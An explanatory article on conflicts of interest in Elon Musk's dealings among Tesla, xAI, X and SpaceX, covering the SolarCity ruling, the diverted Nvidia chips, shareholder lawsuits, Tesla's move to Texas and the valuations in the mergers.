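# Elon Musk's dealings between xAI, Tesla and X, and what they show about conflicts of interest at AI companies

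## Why do dealings between Musk's companies create a conflict of interest?

Elon Musk runs two large companies with different sets of owners. Tesla, the electric-car maker, has been publicly traded since 2010, and Musk owns a minority of its shares. He controls SpaceX, the rocket company. Since February 2026, SpaceX has also included xAI, the artificial-intelligence company he founded in 2023, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter.

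Musk's companies trade with each other, and Tesla and xAI have wanted the same chips and engineers. When Musk makes a decision for Tesla that also affects xAI, he has a financial stake in both companies, but not an equal one. Tesla shareholders have sued, alleging that he favoured xAI, and no court has ruled on the merits of their claims. The case bears on the wider question of whether the law, or a company's own rules, should bar leaders of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) from holding stakes in companies that deal with theirs.

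### Who owned and ran what

Musk joined Tesla's board in April 2004 and became chief executive in October 2008, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* for 2025, an amended annual filing. Other people own most of Tesla. The company put Musk's stake at 20.3% at the end of 2025, including about 304 million shares he could acquire by exercising options. Without those shares, his stake was roughly 13%.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for about $44 billion, took it private and renamed it X. In March 2023 he became chief executive of the new company xAI, which he announced publicly that July. Private companies do not have to disclose each owner's stake, so Musk's exact shares of X and xAI are harder to determine than his share of Tesla, but he clearly controlled both. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form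 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes both mergers as transactions between entities "under common control".

Musk has led SpaceX since it was founded in 2002. In April 2026, before SpaceX went public, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The May version of the filing put his share of the votes at 85.1%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His share of the votes is larger than his share of the equity because SpaceX has two classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting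 control* (2026).

The mergers removed some of the boundaries between Musk's companies, but a very important one remains between Tesla and everything now inside SpaceX.

### The incentive, in numbers

Someone who runs two companies and owns a larger share of one can profit by moving value to it from the other. Suppose a person owns 20% of company A and 50% of company B, and runs both. Company A sells B batteries worth $300 million for $200 million, which moves $100 million of value from A to B. The person loses $20 million through their stake in A but gains $50 million through their stake in B, for a net gain of $30 million. A's other owners lose $80 million, and B's other owners gain $50 million.

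Moving a dollar from A to B leaves total wealth unchanged, but a person who owns part of both gains the difference between the two stakes, here 30 cents. The person would gain nothing if the stakes were equal, and would be tempted to move money from B to A if they owned more of A.

Musk reportedly holds 20.3% of Tesla, counting options, and about 42% of SpaceX, so very roughly he would gain 22 cents for every dollar of value moved from Tesla to SpaceX. Without the options, the gain would be about 29 cents. Both figures change whenever either company issues shares, and they show an incentive to move value, not evidence that Musk did so. Many deals between related companies also create value that neither company would have had alone, and then both sets of owners can gain. But an outside Tesla shareholder usually cannot tell whether a deal creates value or just transfers it, and Musk, who is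 best placed to know, has a reason to prefer one answer.

Underpricing is easier to identify with batteries because they have a market price. It is harder to put a value on a chief executive's attention or a place in the queue for scarce chips, which have no market price.

### What the law calls these things

Directors and officers owe their company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its owners. A chief executive choosing a chip supplier must therefore choose the one that suits the company, even if their family owns another supplier.

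Self-dealing means using a position of trust to arrange a transaction in which one has a personal financial interest. A clear example is a director who has the company rent an office in a building the director owns, at twice the going rate.

"Related-party transaction" is a broader and more neutral term for any deal between a company and its insiders, or another business they own or control. Such deals are legal and common. Tesla disclosed many for 2025. It received about $430.1 million from xAI, mostly for Megapacks, its very large batteries, and $143.3 million from SpaceX, mostly for vehicles. It spent $3.3 million on advertising on X and $4.8 million on a security company that Musk owns. Tesla's written policy requires the board's audit committee to approve any transaction above $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. The committee considers, among other things, whether an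 unrelated company would have got similar terms.

A corporate opportunity is a business opportunity that belongs to a company, so a director may not take it personally without its consent. For example, if a mining company's geologists find ore under a neighbouring field, a director who learns of it at a board meeting may not buy the field for himself without the company's consent. One dispute between Musk and Tesla's shareholders is whether xAI was an opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

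In June 2024, those shareholders, a Cleveland pension fund and two individuals, brought a derivative suit against Musk and Tesla's directors. A derivative suit is a lawsuit on a company's behalf, usually against its leaders, in which any damages go to the company. Such suits exist because a board will rarely sue its own chief executive. The shareholders want the court to make Musk hand the xAI stake over to Tesla, according to Corporate Board Member's *New Tesla Lawsuit Raises Questions About Independence And Oversight*.

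### How a court tests such a deal: SolarCity

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, which installed and financed solar panels, is one deal between Musk's companies that has gone through a full trial and an appeal. On 21 June 2016 Tesla announced that it would buy SolarCity for Tesla shares then worth about $2.6 billion. Two of Musk's cousins had founded SolarCity, and Musk chaired its board and was its largest shareholder. Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated, arguing that Musk had pushed a servile board into rescuing an insolvent company. They sought more than $13 billion (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023, *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*). The other directors settled before trial, which left Musk as the only defendant.

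Musk's shares alone do not explain the conflict. He owned about 22% of Tesla and 21.9% of SolarCity, so by the arithmetic above he would have gained almost nothing from an overpayment. But SpaceX had bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds, and Musk's relatives had money and jobs at stake. A rule based only on share percentages would have missed most of the conflict.

Delaware courts normally leave business decisions alone. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, on proper information and for the company. That presumption falls away when a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, or when conflicts taint most of the board. The court then applies its strictest test, called entire fairness, and the defendant usually has to prove two things:

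- **Fair process:** who proposed the deal and when, who negotiated it, what the directors knew, and how they and the shareholders came to approve it.
- **Fair price:** whether the company paid what the thing was worth, judged by assets, earnings, market value and prospects.

The judge weighs the two together. Price counts for most, although a bad enough process can sink a deal even at a fair price. At the time of the SolarCity case a controlling shareholder could get back to the lenient rule by accepting two protections from the outset: negotiation by a special committee, meaning a group of directors with no stake in the deal and the power to reject it, and a vote by a majority of the other shareholders. (Delaware's legislature made the lenient rule easier to reach in 2025.)

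Tesla's board held the vote but never formed the committee. The judge, Vice Chancellor Slights, found no clear explanation for this in the trial record (*In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, 2022). His ruling describes what happened without a committee. Before Tesla's board had agreed to anything, Musk told a cousin that Tesla would buy SolarCity. Without telling the board, he had Tesla's finance chief prepare an analysis of the deal. He helped pick Tesla's lawyers, spoke often with its bankers outside the boardroom, and explained in an early discussion of price why Tesla might need to pay a 30% premium, more than the bankers recommended. Musk recused himself only some of the time, so he did not always step out of decisions in which he had a personal interest.

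Musk still won, on 27 April 2022. Slights did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla or whether the board was conflicted. He assumed both against Musk, applied the strict test and found that the deal passed. Robyn Denholm, a director with no financial interest in SolarCity, had led the board's work, and the board had made Musk wait until it judged the timing right for Tesla. Slights wrote that "a patently fair price ultimately carries the day," and he found that SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla paid.

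The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result on 6 June 2023. *Entire Fairness Does Not Require Perfection*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that the court dealt with at least 11 flaws in the process and agreed that the deal's strengths outweighed them. The justices faulted Slights, the lower court judge, for not explaining how much weight SolarCity's share price deserved against the other evidence of value, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”*, by the law firm Dechert. They still found ample support for a fair price.

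Slights criticized how Musk behaved, calling the case a "parable of unnecessary peril." He said Musk should have stepped away entirely, offering input only when asked, and the board should have formed a committee of clearly independent directors, even a committee of one. But the conflict does not prove harm, since the court found after an eleven-day trial that Tesla's shareholders had received fair value. The final decision came nearly seven years after the deal was announced.

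### Four possible safeguards

Politicians are asking similar questions about OpenAI because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in companies that deal with it. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman in a letter that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest where money from nonprofits goes into start-ups. Six Republican state attorneys general have urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to examine Altman's investments, and the committee's findings may inform legislation, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

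The possible rules differ mainly in how much they leave to the judgment of the people involved. A ban on outside stakes leaves the least, because a leader would have to sell, resign or stop the dealings. A disclosure rule requires only that the leader tell the board, and perhaps the public, what he or she owns. The other safeguards depend on disclosure, since nobody can police a conflict they don't know about. Some of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman in November 2023 felt they could not assess possible conflicts at all without proper disclosures, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Recusal removes the leader from a particular decision, if he or she really stays out of it. Approval by independent directors or the other shareholders gives the decision to people with no stake in the other side of the deal.

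The main argument for a ban is that some conflicts are too constant to manage deal by deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) came close to this argument in a letter to Denholm, Tesla's chair, saying that the founding of xAI gave Musk an "unavoidable" conflict. Recusal works for an occasional merger, but it is hard to see how it could work for a chief executive who decides every week where to send engineers, chips and attention. Warren also pointed out that Musk had once taken the stricter course, by leaving OpenAI's board in 2018. He later said he left because Tesla had begun competing with OpenAI for staff, although OpenAI's leaders say he left after failing to win control. Corporate Board Member, a trade publication for directors, raised a milder idea, suggesting that companies could limit how many companies a chief executive may run, as many already limit how many boards a director may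 sit on. Neither Warren nor the magazine proposed an outright ban on stakes.

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity is the best argument against a flat ban, though Slights was not discussing one. The court found that the purchase was "highly beneficial to Tesla", and a ban would have blocked it unless Musk had first sold his stake in one of the companies. The same is true of ordinary trade, such as Tesla's battery sales to xAI, if the terms are as good as a stranger would get. Musk has also defended keeping AI work in a separate company by saying, in a remark Warren quotes, that some of the best AI engineers would join a start-up but not a large, established company like Tesla. If he is right, forcing him to choose between the companies might have deprived Tesla's shareholders of a useful partner without bringing the engineers to Tesla. But Warren concluded from the same remark that Musk may have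 founded xAI precisely because it could compete with Tesla for talent.

The wording of a ban would matter too. A rule against stakes in companies that "deal with" one's own would cover Tesla's battery sales to xAI, which have a market price and are disclosed by Tesla, but not a rival that bought nothing from Tesla and hired the same people.

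## Did Musk divert chips, staff and business from Tesla to xAI?

Musk has admitted that chips meant for Tesla went to X and xAI instead, and he has talked openly about one engineer who left Tesla for xAI. The claim that xAI used Tesla's data is so far based on suspicion. No court has ruled on the largest question, whether Musk should have built xAI inside Tesla.

### The 12,000 chips

In late 2023 AI companies were competing for the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia makes for training AI models. Tesla wanted them for its self-driving software, and X and xAI wanted them too. That December, Nvidia staff wrote in an internal memo that Musk was putting X ahead of Tesla "by redirecting 12k of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla". CNBC obtained the memo and reported on it on 4 June 2024.

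In return, Tesla would get the 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June, according to the memo as reported in Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*. Tesla would therefore still get its chips, but later. CNBC valued the delayed chips at more than $500 million, or roughly $42,000 each, and said the delay lasted months. The memo, as quoted, does not split the 12,000 between January and June, so a given chip may have reached Tesla a few weeks late or half a year late.

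Musk confirmed the diversion the same day. He wrote on X that "Tesla had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100 chips.

If that is right, it's a good answer to the charge that Tesla was harmed, because Tesla would have had half a billion dollars of hardware sitting unused in a warehouse. The dates roughly fit, since the new hall was still unfinished in June 2024, when the last of the replacement chips were due.

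Other evidence fits the warehouse explanation less well. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk admits diverting Tesla’s AI chips to his other companies*, noted that Tesla said it more than doubled its AI computing capacity in the first quarter of 2024. It must therefore have had room for many new chips just after the diversion, though those chips may have filled all of it. In late March Musk wrote that Tesla was "no longer AI training compute constrained". Hetzner thought this might mean that, until recently, Tesla had had the space and power but too few chips. If so, that was probably the case in December 2023, and the warehouse explanation looks doubtful.

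It is also unclear why Tesla ordered chips it could not install. Hetzner suggested that Tesla may have been afraid to give up a delivery slot while the chips were so scarce. In her letter to Tesla's chair, Warren pointed out that Musk had told investors in 2023 that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it. She concluded that he had put a private company ahead of Tesla, exaggerated Tesla's AI plans, or both. But a construction delay would also explain the facts without any bad faith, since Tesla could have wanted every chip it could get and still not have been ready for these ones.

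Musk's reply leaves open who decided for Tesla. Even if the chips would have sat idle, Tesla's early place in the queue was valuable, and X got to use it. An executive with no stake in X might have asked X for a fee, looked for space to rent where Tesla could run the chips, or agreed to the same swap. Musk's posts, as news outlets reported them, do not identify anyone without a stake in X who weighed those choices. In the SolarCity case, a fair price made up for a flawed process. Here, the only reported compensation for Tesla's earlier chips is later ones, and nobody has estimated the delay's monetary value.

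CNBC also saw Nvidia emails about the accuracy of what Musk told investors. On an earnings call on 23 April 2024, he said that Tesla had about 35,000 H100s running and would have around 85,000 by the end of the year. Five days later he wrote that Tesla would spend around $10 billion on AI in 2024. Nvidia staff wrote in an email that the spending claim "conflicts with bookings and FY 2025 forecasts", according to Electrek (2024). According to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024), Musk replied that about half of Tesla's AI spending was internal, such as on its own supercomputer and the sensors in its cars, and that his best guess for Nvidia purchases was $3 billion to $4 billion.

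His figures are consistent with each other, since another 50,000 H100s at $42,000 apiece would cost about $2.1 billion, which fits within $3 billion to $4 billion. That doesn't settle whether Tesla had placed the orders, and the press accounts of the emails do not give Nvidia's own total. Investors were valuing Tesla partly on its AI plans, so if Musk overstated its purchases while moving its chips elsewhere, shareholders had a poor idea of how much computing power Tesla would have.

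### Engineers, data and the business itself

Shareholders allege that at least 11 employees left Tesla for xAI. The best known is Ethan Knight, a machine-learning scientist. Musk says Knight had been planning to join OpenAI, so Tesla would have lost him anyway. Musk has called the competition for AI staff the craziest talent war he has ever seen, and some engineers may well have been leaving whatever he did.

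Like the warehouse defence, this one is weak because it depends on Musk's account of what Tesla would have done otherwise, and he gained from what did happen. When an engineer gets an outside offer, a company normally decides whether to match it. A chief executive who owns much of the company making the offer has less reason to try to keep the engineer. The number of departures doesn't show how many of the 11 would have stayed if Tesla had tried hard to keep them.

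Musk had moved Tesla staff before. During a trial over his pay, he confirmed that he had sent 50 Tesla engineers, whom he described as volunteers, to help at Twitter after he bought it. James Murdoch, one of the Tesla directors responsible for checking such arrangements, knew little about this one. Murdoch, who sat on the board's audit and governance committees, testified a few weeks after Musk and could not give even a "ballpark" figure when asked about the decision, according to Hetzner.

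The data allegation is the weakest of the set. The Cleveland pension fund and its co-plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that Musk "has already or intends to have xAI harvest data from Tesla" without proper payment. They made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs suspect but cannot yet prove. The suspicion has some support, because xAI said at its launch that it would work with Tesla, and some xAI investors reportedly expected Tesla's data to give it an advantage over competitors. Neither fact shows that xAI received any data from Tesla, or on what terms.

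The shareholders also make a broader claim, that xAI itself was a corporate opportunity that belonged to Tesla. They say Musk could have avoided the fights over chips, staff and data by making xAI a Tesla subsidiary. Statements by Tesla's leaders support their case. In January 2024 Musk described Tesla as an AI and robotics company that many people mistake for a car company, and Tesla's finance chief has called AI the company's most important priority. But xAI set out to build a language model, while Tesla's AI work was on driving and robots. A court might find that these were different lines of business, even though they used the same chips and people.

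On 15 January 2024 Musk, who owned about 13% of Tesla, said he wanted around 25% of the votes before he built it into a leader in AI, and that otherwise he would rather build AI products elsewhere. He had already founded xAI, where he could take that work. Any shareholder may ask for more votes, but as Tesla's chief executive Musk had a duty to pursue its business however many he had. The statement is awkward for his defence because in it he treated Tesla as a natural home for the products and made their location depend on what he personally received. It doesn't prove that he withheld anything in particular from Tesla.

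### The board's answer

Two days after the chip story broke, and after Musk had confirmed the diversion, Tesla's chair, Denholm, told CNBC that "it's not true". Warren cited the remark as evidence that the board was misleading shareholders. But her letter doesn't include the question Denholm was answering, and Denholm may have been denying something narrower, such as harm to Tesla.

Warren sent the letter on 8 August 2024 and requested answers to its ten questions by 23 August. She asked whether the board had investigated the diversion and what it had found, what it did after Musk's statement about 25% control, how many Tesla employees had worked for xAI, and who had paid for their time. An outsider would need these facts to judge whether Tesla was treated fairly, and a board that had supervised the arrangements could have supplied most of them quickly.

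Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Carlson, 2024, *Sen. Elizabeth Warren asks Tesla’s board to probe Elon Musk’s potential conflicts*). Warren wrote that the board had never answered a December 2022 letter about Musk's use of Tesla's resources at Twitter. She had since asked the Securities and Exchange Commission twice to investigate. Seventeen investors who shared her worry had asked the board in April 2023 to remove directors with close ties to Musk, and to either limit his outside commitments or announce a succession plan.

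A senator acting alone can publish questions but cannot make a company answer them. If a lawsuit gets far enough, the shareholders can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a court can make the company comply.

### Three lawsuits and a move to Texas

Tesla was a Delaware company until June 2024, and its bylaws sent derivative suits to Delaware's courts. On 17 April 2024 it announced that it would ask shareholders to approve a move to Texas and a new forum bylaw, which would require shareholder suits against its leaders to be heard in Texas courts. The vote was set for 13 June.

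Shareholders filed three derivative suits before the vote, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The first, filed on 24 May, alleged insider trading. On 10 June Rhode Island's public employees' pension fund sued, accusing Musk, among other things, of taking a corporate opportunity by founding xAI and of using Tesla employees at Twitter and xAI. On 13 June the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individuals filed the third suit. They also objected to the founding of xAI and the hiring of Tesla's staff, and added claims about the chips and the data. Both pension funds also sued Tesla's directors for failing to supervise Musk.

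Later that day, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the move and the forum bylaw.

Almost two years after that vote, on 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits. She had taken over the cases from Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who had voided Musk's $56 billion pay package in 2024. McCormick stepped aside after Musk accused her of endorsing a LinkedIn post that mocked him, though she said that if she had clicked on it at all, it was by accident. David held that the Texas forum bylaw applied and that the shareholders had to sue in Texas. She therefore did not need to decide the defendants' other argument, that the shareholders had no right to sue on Tesla's behalf without first asking the board to do so. She also did not decide whether Musk had done anything wrong.

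The shareholders' main objection was that a court should judge its right to hear a case by the facts on the day of filing, when Tesla's bylaws still named Delaware. David answered that the decisions they relied on concerned a federal law about transfers between federal courts, which did not apply. She pointed to three cases, two in California and one in Massachusetts, in which courts had enforced forum bylaws that companies adopted after shareholders sued. She thought the argument for enforcing the bylaw was stronger here because Tesla had announced it before anyone sued and adopted it within days or weeks, before the defendants had appeared in court.

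They also argued that Tesla still had to face these suits in Delaware, because Delaware law preserves a company's existing obligations when it leaves the state. David found no such obligation, because shareholders buy their shares knowing that a company may change its bylaws, and so never had a permanent right to a particular court. Delaware forbids bylaws that keep shareholders out of its courts, but only for Delaware companies, and Tesla was no longer one when it adopted the bylaw.

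Their last objection, about fairness, was that Tesla had misled shareholders before the vote about their rights under Texas law, and that Texas law would treat them worse. David replied that this was a complaint about the move itself. Nobody claimed that shareholders had misunderstood the forum bylaw, and she would not weigh one state's law against another's after shareholders had chosen. Tesla also conceded that Delaware law would still govern the merits of claims from before the move, so in principle a different court would apply the same legal standard to them.

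Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) reports that law professors disagreed about the ruling. Benjamin Edwards of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought it sensible because a vote to leave a state should not set off a rush of lawsuits that the new state would forbid. Ann Lipton of Colorado Law thought the court was trying "to take the political heat off" after decades in which Delaware's judges had kept cases that depended on Delaware law. Jessica Erickson of the University of Richmond worried about the incentive for companies to leave. Shareholders usually ask a company for documents before they sue, so a company that receives a damaging request could quickly move to another state before the suit is filed.

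Erickson's worry seems the more serious one for conflicts of interest in general, although it fits Tesla's case poorly. Lawrence Hamermesh of Widener University noted that Musk wanted to leave because of the pay ruling, not to escape these suits, and Tesla announced the move before the suits were filed. Judges can also refuse to enforce a late bylaw where it would be unfair, and the defendants accepted that refusing might be right once the parties had spent real time on a case.

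The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

### What it costs to sue Tesla now

Between the vote in 2024 and the dismissal in 2026, a Texas law took effect that lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Moves to Stymie Shareholder Lawsuits After Musk Pay Saga* (2025) reported that Tesla adopted the full 3% on 15 May 2025, the day after the law took effect, for any shareholder seeking to "institute or maintain" such a suit.

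At that time, 3% of Tesla was about 97 million shares, worth about $34 billion, according to a report carried by radio station 97.9 WEVE. Richard Tornetta, the shareholder whose suit led McCormick to void Musk's pay package, owned nine shares when he sued.

The threshold has since risen because Tesla has issued more shares. Tesla's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) lists 3,755,723,871 shares outstanding on 16 April 2026, and 3% of that is about 112.7 million. At roughly $350 a share, the price implied by the May 2025 figures, a shareholder suing over a delay to $500 million of chips would need a stake worth about $39 billion, nearly 80 times the value of the chips. Each $100 rise in the share price would add about $11 billion to that.

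Very few investors qualify. A shareholder proposal to repeal the rule, which PRI published as *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*, named four in 2025: Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Musk. The first three are large fund managers that hold shares in thousands of companies and rarely sue any of them. The New York state comptroller's office proposed the repeal at Tesla's 2025 annual meeting, but it failed to win a majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*.

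There is a reasonable case for some threshold, because derivative suits are expensive, the company bears much of the cost, and someone with nine shares has almost nothing to lose by bringing a weak one. But a threshold this high stops nearly everyone from suing, however strong their case, at a company whose chief executive trades with it through his other businesses.

It is uncertain whether the 3% rule would apply to the xAI claims if the shareholders refiled them in Texas. Texas courts would follow their own procedure while applying Delaware law to the merits, and nobody seems to know whether the threshold counts as procedure. "I wouldn't want to predict how that comes out in Texas," Hamermesh told Bloomberg Government. Christine Hurt of Southern Methodist University pointed out that the plaintiffs could hardly have foreseen a rule that nobody proposed until almost a year after they sued.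 She thought that might have mattered to David, who had relied on the advance notice of the forum bylaw, but might not matter to a Texas judge.

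## Who could refuse the deals that joined X, xAI, SpaceX and Tesla?

Because it is so hard to sue Tesla after a deal, its shareholders depend more on someone who can refuse a bad one beforehand. Between March 2025 and December 2026, Musk's companies discussed four large deals with each other. xAI bought X, Tesla agreed to invest in xAI, and SpaceX then bought xAI. The fourth, a merger of Tesla and SpaceX, collapsed when the directors negotiating for the two sides could not agree on a price.

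### xAI buys X

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, paying entirely in shares. The owners of both companies became owners of a new parent, XAI Holdings, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025). Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt from $45 billion.

In an all-share deal, the ratio between the two companies' prices determines how ownership is split, so Musk could have doubled both prices without changing anyone's share. At the prices he set, X's owners got 33/113 of the combined company, or about 29%. If he had halved only X's price, they would have got 16.5/96.5, or about 17%.

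If the lower value was right, the combined company would have been worth $96.5 billion, and X's owners would have received $28.2 billion of that for a business worth $16.5 billion. The $11.7 billion difference would have come from xAI's owners, so anyone who had backed only xAI had a lot at stake.

Both prices had some recent support. Musk had sounded out investors in February about funding xAI at a valuation of roughly $75 billion, according to Turner (2025), in *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*. X had just raised close to $1 billion of new equity at about the value Musk paid in 2022, but those investors were buying a small stake, not bidding for the whole company. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought it no coincidence that the $45 billion price was $1 billion more than the 2022 purchase, according to Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought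 by his AI company*. That price was also about 20 times the $2.26 billion in worldwide ad sales that the research firm Emarketer projected for X in 2025, although X has other income.

X's lenders also seem to have gained. Seven banks had been stuck with $13 billion of loans from the Twitter purchase for two years, and finished selling them only the month before the merger. Espen Robak, who values hard-to-sell assets, told Reuters that the debt was worth more after the merger. This would be expected if xAI was the stronger company and its shareholders were taking on a weaker one.

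Musk was an executive and a director of both X and xAI. An xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had not asked investors to approve the deal, though he had told them the two companies were already working closely together. Neither Bensinger nor Turner identified anyone who negotiated the price for the other owners of either company. Some investors were pleased, including Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia, who said he had requested the deal and that his companies were the second-largest investors in both X and xAI. Because he had large stakes in both, he had less reason than most investors to worry about how the companies were valued relative to each other.

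Musk's stated reason was to combine the companies' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, agreed that the deal was good for both companies. She said xAI's chatbot, Grok, would get a vast amount of training data, and xAI could cut off competitors' access to it. This is a reasonable argument for merging, but it doesn't justify any particular price, since the companies could have pooled their data at any price.

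### What Tesla sells to xAI

Tesla was already selling a lot to xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Of the 2026 total, $269 million was for Megapacks bought in a single month. For 2025, Tesla reported only $430.1 million of revenue from xAI, but the two companies may have recorded some sales at different times.

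Tesla offers Grok in its cars, but its expenses under its agreements with xAI were only about $4.0 million in 2025. So the main risk to Tesla's shareholders from this trade is that Tesla charges xAI too little for its batteries. Tesla stated in its annual filing that it sold vehicles to SpaceX at rates available to unrelated customers. It gave no such assurance when it described the Megapack sales to xAI, although its audit committee is supposed to consider the same question before approving them.

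### The vote in November 2025

That November, Tesla's shareholders voted on a shareholder proposal asking the board to authorise an investment in xAI. The board made no recommendation. The vote was advisory, so the board could decide whether to invest regardless of the result.

Holders of 1.06 billion shares voted for the proposal that Tesla invest in xAI and holders of 916.3 million voted against, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). Holders of another 473 million abstained, more than twice the abstentions on any other proposal that year. The proposal won 54% of the votes for and against, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to 43%.

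Some reports gave 38% instead. That would fit a total of about 2.8 billion shares, some 340 million more than the sum of the three figures above. The extra shares were probably broker non-votes, which count as present at a meeting although the brokers holding them have no instructions on a particular proposal.

None of these percentages shows how Tesla's outside shareholders alone voted, because the totals do not separate out Musk's votes. His trust held about 413 million shares at the end of 2025. If he voted them all in favour, the other shareholders who took a side opposed the investment by about 916 million votes to 647 million, but if he abstained, they supported it.

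### Tesla invests anyway

On 16 January 2026, about ten weeks after the vote, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. It told shareholders on 28 January with its quarterly results, and Fortune (2026) called the news one of several surprises that day. Tesla was buying preferred shares in a $20 billion funding round that valued xAI at about $230 billion, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026).

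Tesla's best defence is that outsiders had already agreed to the price. It said it invested on market terms consistent with those of the round's other investors, who included Nvidia, Cisco, Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The round's purchase agreement was dated 19 December, four weeks before Tesla signed. Nvidia had a second reason to invest because it sells chips to xAI, but Fidelity had no such reason. Their participation is better evidence of a fair price than anything known about xAI's purchase of X.

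Tesla said the investment fit its business strategy because it makes AI for machines such as cars and robots, while xAI makes digital products such as Grok. The companies also signed a framework agreement for evaluating possible joint work. The explanation Electrek quotes did not mention the November vote. Electrek objected that a fair price does not settle whether Tesla should have invested in Musk's private company at all, and noted that Musk had earlier said Tesla did not need xAI to build AI products. It argued that an independent board would have waited until the lawsuit over xAI's founding ended. It also reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, so Tesla's $2 billion would cover about two months.

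Tesla's stake in xAI gives its shareholders a share of whatever xAI gains, but it is too small to protect them much. At a $230 billion valuation, $2 billion buys about 0.9% of xAI, so Tesla would recover less than a cent of each dollar of value that moved from Tesla to xAI. The agreement to evaluate joint projects could be worth more, but its value depends on terms the companies had yet to negotiate.

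Tesla cited a review consistent with the board's fiduciary duties and its policy on related-party transactions, according to Pulse 2.0's *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (2026). That policy required the audit committee to approve the deal, so the committee could have refused it. In April 2026 its members were Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch, all of whom the board classes as independent. Tesla's annual filing describes the policy and the investment, but does not report how the committee voted or whether it considered alternatives.

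### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX bought xAI before Tesla had paid for its xAI shares. In late January, SpaceX was considering a merger with either Tesla or xAI, and some investors were pushing for Tesla, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026). SpaceX signed the agreement to buy xAI on 31 January and completed the purchase two days later.

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That gave xAI's owners about 20% of the combined company, compared with about 11% if xAI had been valued at half as much. This time SpaceX's outside investors had the most to lose from a high price for xAI. xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses,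 according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

The price for xAI appears to match what outside investors had just paid. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) converted each xAI share into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share and let xAI's staff choose $75.46 in cash instead. Tesla ended up with 18,990,195 SpaceX shares. After adjusting for a later five-for-one split, that corresponds to about 26.5 million xAI shares, so Tesla paid about $75.46 a share for its $2 billion investment. The comparison assumes that the other investors in that round paid the same price as Tesla.

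The ratio also depends on SpaceX's valuation. If $1 trillion was too low for SpaceX, its investors gave up too much of their company even if $250 billion was right for xAI. Neither company got a fairness opinion, an investment bank's written view that a price is fair, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). The companies also did not consult all their investors.

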